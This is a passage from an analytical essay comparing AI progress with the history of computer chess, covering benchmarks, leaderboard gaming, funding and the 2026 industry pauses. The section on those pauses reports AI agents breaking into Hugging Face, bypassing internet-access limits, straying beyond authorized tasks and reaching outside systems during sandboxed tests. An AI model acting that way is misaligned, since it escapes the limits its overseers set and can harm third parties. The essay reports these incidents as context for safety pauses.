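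All these divisions assume that better methods help small and large models equally. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier work implied that efficiency had improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but in small experiments and published results, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. They attributed most of the rest to the switch to transformers, whose advantage over older networks grows with compute.

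So a company with little compute would have gained much less from the transformer than one with a great deal. Christiano had raised the same possibility for chess engines when he separated better software from software adapted to bigger computers. Money and ideas multiplied each other's effect, so progress can't be fully divided into a percentage for each. The change of pace in 2024 probably needed both. Reasoning methods increased the gains from compute, and companies could use them at once because they had already bought the chips and trained strong models on text.

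### A crowded field

Christiano expected steady progress in fields where many people compete, and jumps mainly in neglected ones such as Go before AlphaGo. Few fields have had as many competitors as language models, and progress on Epoch AI's index has indeed been steady.

The leaders are also close together. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the index changed 17 times after February 2024, and that a model typically held it for about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is about 2 points. The uncertainty in a single score can be larger than that (OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, has a 90 percent interval about 5 points wide), so some of the changes of leader may be noise.

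Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a chapter of its 2025 AI Index, reports a similar pattern in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models fell from 11.9 percent in 2024 to 5.4 percent in early 2025. Competition this close resembles the commercial chess engines of the 1990s much more than Go in 2016.

GPT-4 was the largest exception. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release, which suggests it was roughly a year ahead of its rivals. That lead is much smaller than the largest jump on the Swedish chess list, and AlphaGo's jump was larger still.

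Yudkowsky's side can reply that an average over many tests can rise smoothly while single abilities jump, as happened with the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games in 2026. His objection to scales chosen after the event also applies to Epoch AI's index, which was built in 2025. Finally, two separate straight lines fit the data best, which indicates a break in the trend when the field was already crowded. However, the break was a change in the rate of progress, not a sudden leap in level.

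In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 percent or more. Two companies claimed gold-medal scores in 2025. Because Yudkowsky gave this outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano did, it should at least double the odds in favor of his view, which is useful evidence but far from decisive.

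The dispute is mainly about what will happen when AI systems do much of the research themselves. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, according to Globaia, a site that charts global trends. METR added that the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. If the estimate is right and other companies follow, the index should begin to rise faster. Its steady rise up to September 2026 does not rule this out.

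### Medals and rankings

The olympiad offered AI companies no prize money, so their interest in it is a good test of whether prestige motivates them. Like chess in the 1960s, the olympiad had a worldwide reputation for difficulty, clear scoring and a human standard for comparison.

On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 points out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. OpenAI had recruited three former medalists to grade the answers. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score, which the olympiad's coordinators had confirmed. Demis Hassabis said DeepMind had waited because the organizers wanted experts to check the results and the students to be applauded first. OpenAI replied that it had waited until after the closing ceremony.

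The two days mattered only for headlines, not for mathematics or the development of either model, so the hurry to announce is evidence of marketing. The work behind the scores could still earn the respect of other researchers, but only if they had something to examine. OpenAI published the model's proofs but not how it was trained. DeepMind disclosed much more about AlphaProof, its system from the previous year's olympiad, in a scientific paper.

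Prestige probably influenced what the companies worked on more than how much they spent. An olympiad medal brings in little money directly, but a company that can train a model to write long proofs may use similar methods for programming, which customers pay for. A chess program's skill had no other use like this. The prestige of the olympiad is therefore less likely to lead researchers away from useful work than that of chess was.

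Public rankings are more vulnerable to marketing. In April 2025 Meta promoted its new Llama 4 model with a high place on Chatbot Arena, but it had won that place with a special version tuned for conversation, which was different from the one people could download. Makers of chess computers had done much the same when they entered championships with machines that customers could not buy.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best result raises the score even if all the versions are equally good. In that case, if each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest of the 27 would on average be about 20 points too high. Frequent changes of leader therefore show strong competition for first place, but some of the effort goes into raising the ranking rather than improving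 the model.

### Armies, public computers and universities

Governments paid for much of the equipment behind early chess programs, but they play a much smaller part in funding language models. In June 2025 the US Department of Defense gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same limit. The four contracts are worth at most $800 million in total. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta combined spent that much on buildings and equipment about every eight hours.

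The Pentagon was buying what companies had already developed, as the US Army did when it hired Strategy Robot for its poker methods. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had since ended its contracts with Anthropic, which was contesting this. But the company's annualized revenue had risen from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion, according to the same report.

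Losing military contracts did not stop Anthropic's growth. The loss could still matter, because US officials had also called the company a risk to national supply chains, which might deter other customers. A government can influence a company far more by restricting its sales than by buying from it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company named the Pentagon among the risks to its business.

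Public computing programs are also small compared with private ones. The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in 2024 to give academics access to computers and data. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia chips, in 2025. It cost about 0.14 percent of what the four American companies spent in one quarter. The European Union has announced a €20 billion fund for up to five much larger centers.

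Universities have therefore almost stopped producing leading models. The 2025 AI Index attributes nearly 90 percent of the notable models of 2024 to industry, up from 60 percent in 2023. In the 1980s, a university team could overtake the best chess machines because a few students could design a chip and have it made cheaply, but there is no comparable shortcut for training a leading language model.

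Academics still contribute methods. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford University published FlashAttention, which speeds up the transformer's comparison of words by moving less data in and out of memory. Companies soon adopted it. Public institutions in France similarly supplied the best new method for Go before 2014, but companies now employ many of the researchers who might find the next method.

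### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed models that they could have sold, so commercial pressure alone does not set the pace of language models.

During a test in July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on computers) broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The company then paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. It paused more work in September after another agent bypassed limits on its internet access. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized tasks in internal tests. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

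Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a new base model for more than a month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It wanted to better protect the model's weights and other company intellectual property from theft. It also suspended some security tests and some riskier reinforcement learning after four models reached outside computer systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. The company warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

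Sceptics can explain most of this without assuming any sacrifice. A company loses money if somebody steals its most expensive product, so guarding the weights is good business. An agent that ignores its limits is a faulty product, and one that attacks other companies invites lawsuits and regulation. R&D World noted in June that Anthropic was raising the idea of an industry pause while preparing to sell shares to pay for more computing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought the prospectus played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also noted that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and had told investors it would lose to rivals unless its models helped build their successors.

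Anthropic's legal structure gives the opposite view some support. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits the company to balancing shareholders' financial interests against the long-term benefit of humanity, and gives its founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Outside shareholders therefore cannot simply outvote the founders to demand a faster release. But the founders also own shares, and the company can still lose customers.

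The companies gave up some competitive advantage by delaying, even if they also protected themselves. A month is more than half the seven weeks that a model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while it was trying to catch up with Anthropic's revenue. Commercial pressure did not prevent the pauses, but it probably kept them short. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 by early December, little more than two months after the news that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

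Such pauses are too short to have a measurable effect on the overall pace. At 14 points a year, a month's delay across the whole industry would set the index back about 1.2 points, less than the uncertainty in a single score. One company's delay would have an even smaller effect, because its rivals were only weeks behind and kept working. Anthropic uses this as an argument for slowing down together. The argument is sound, but it also gives each company a reason to keep going until the others agree.
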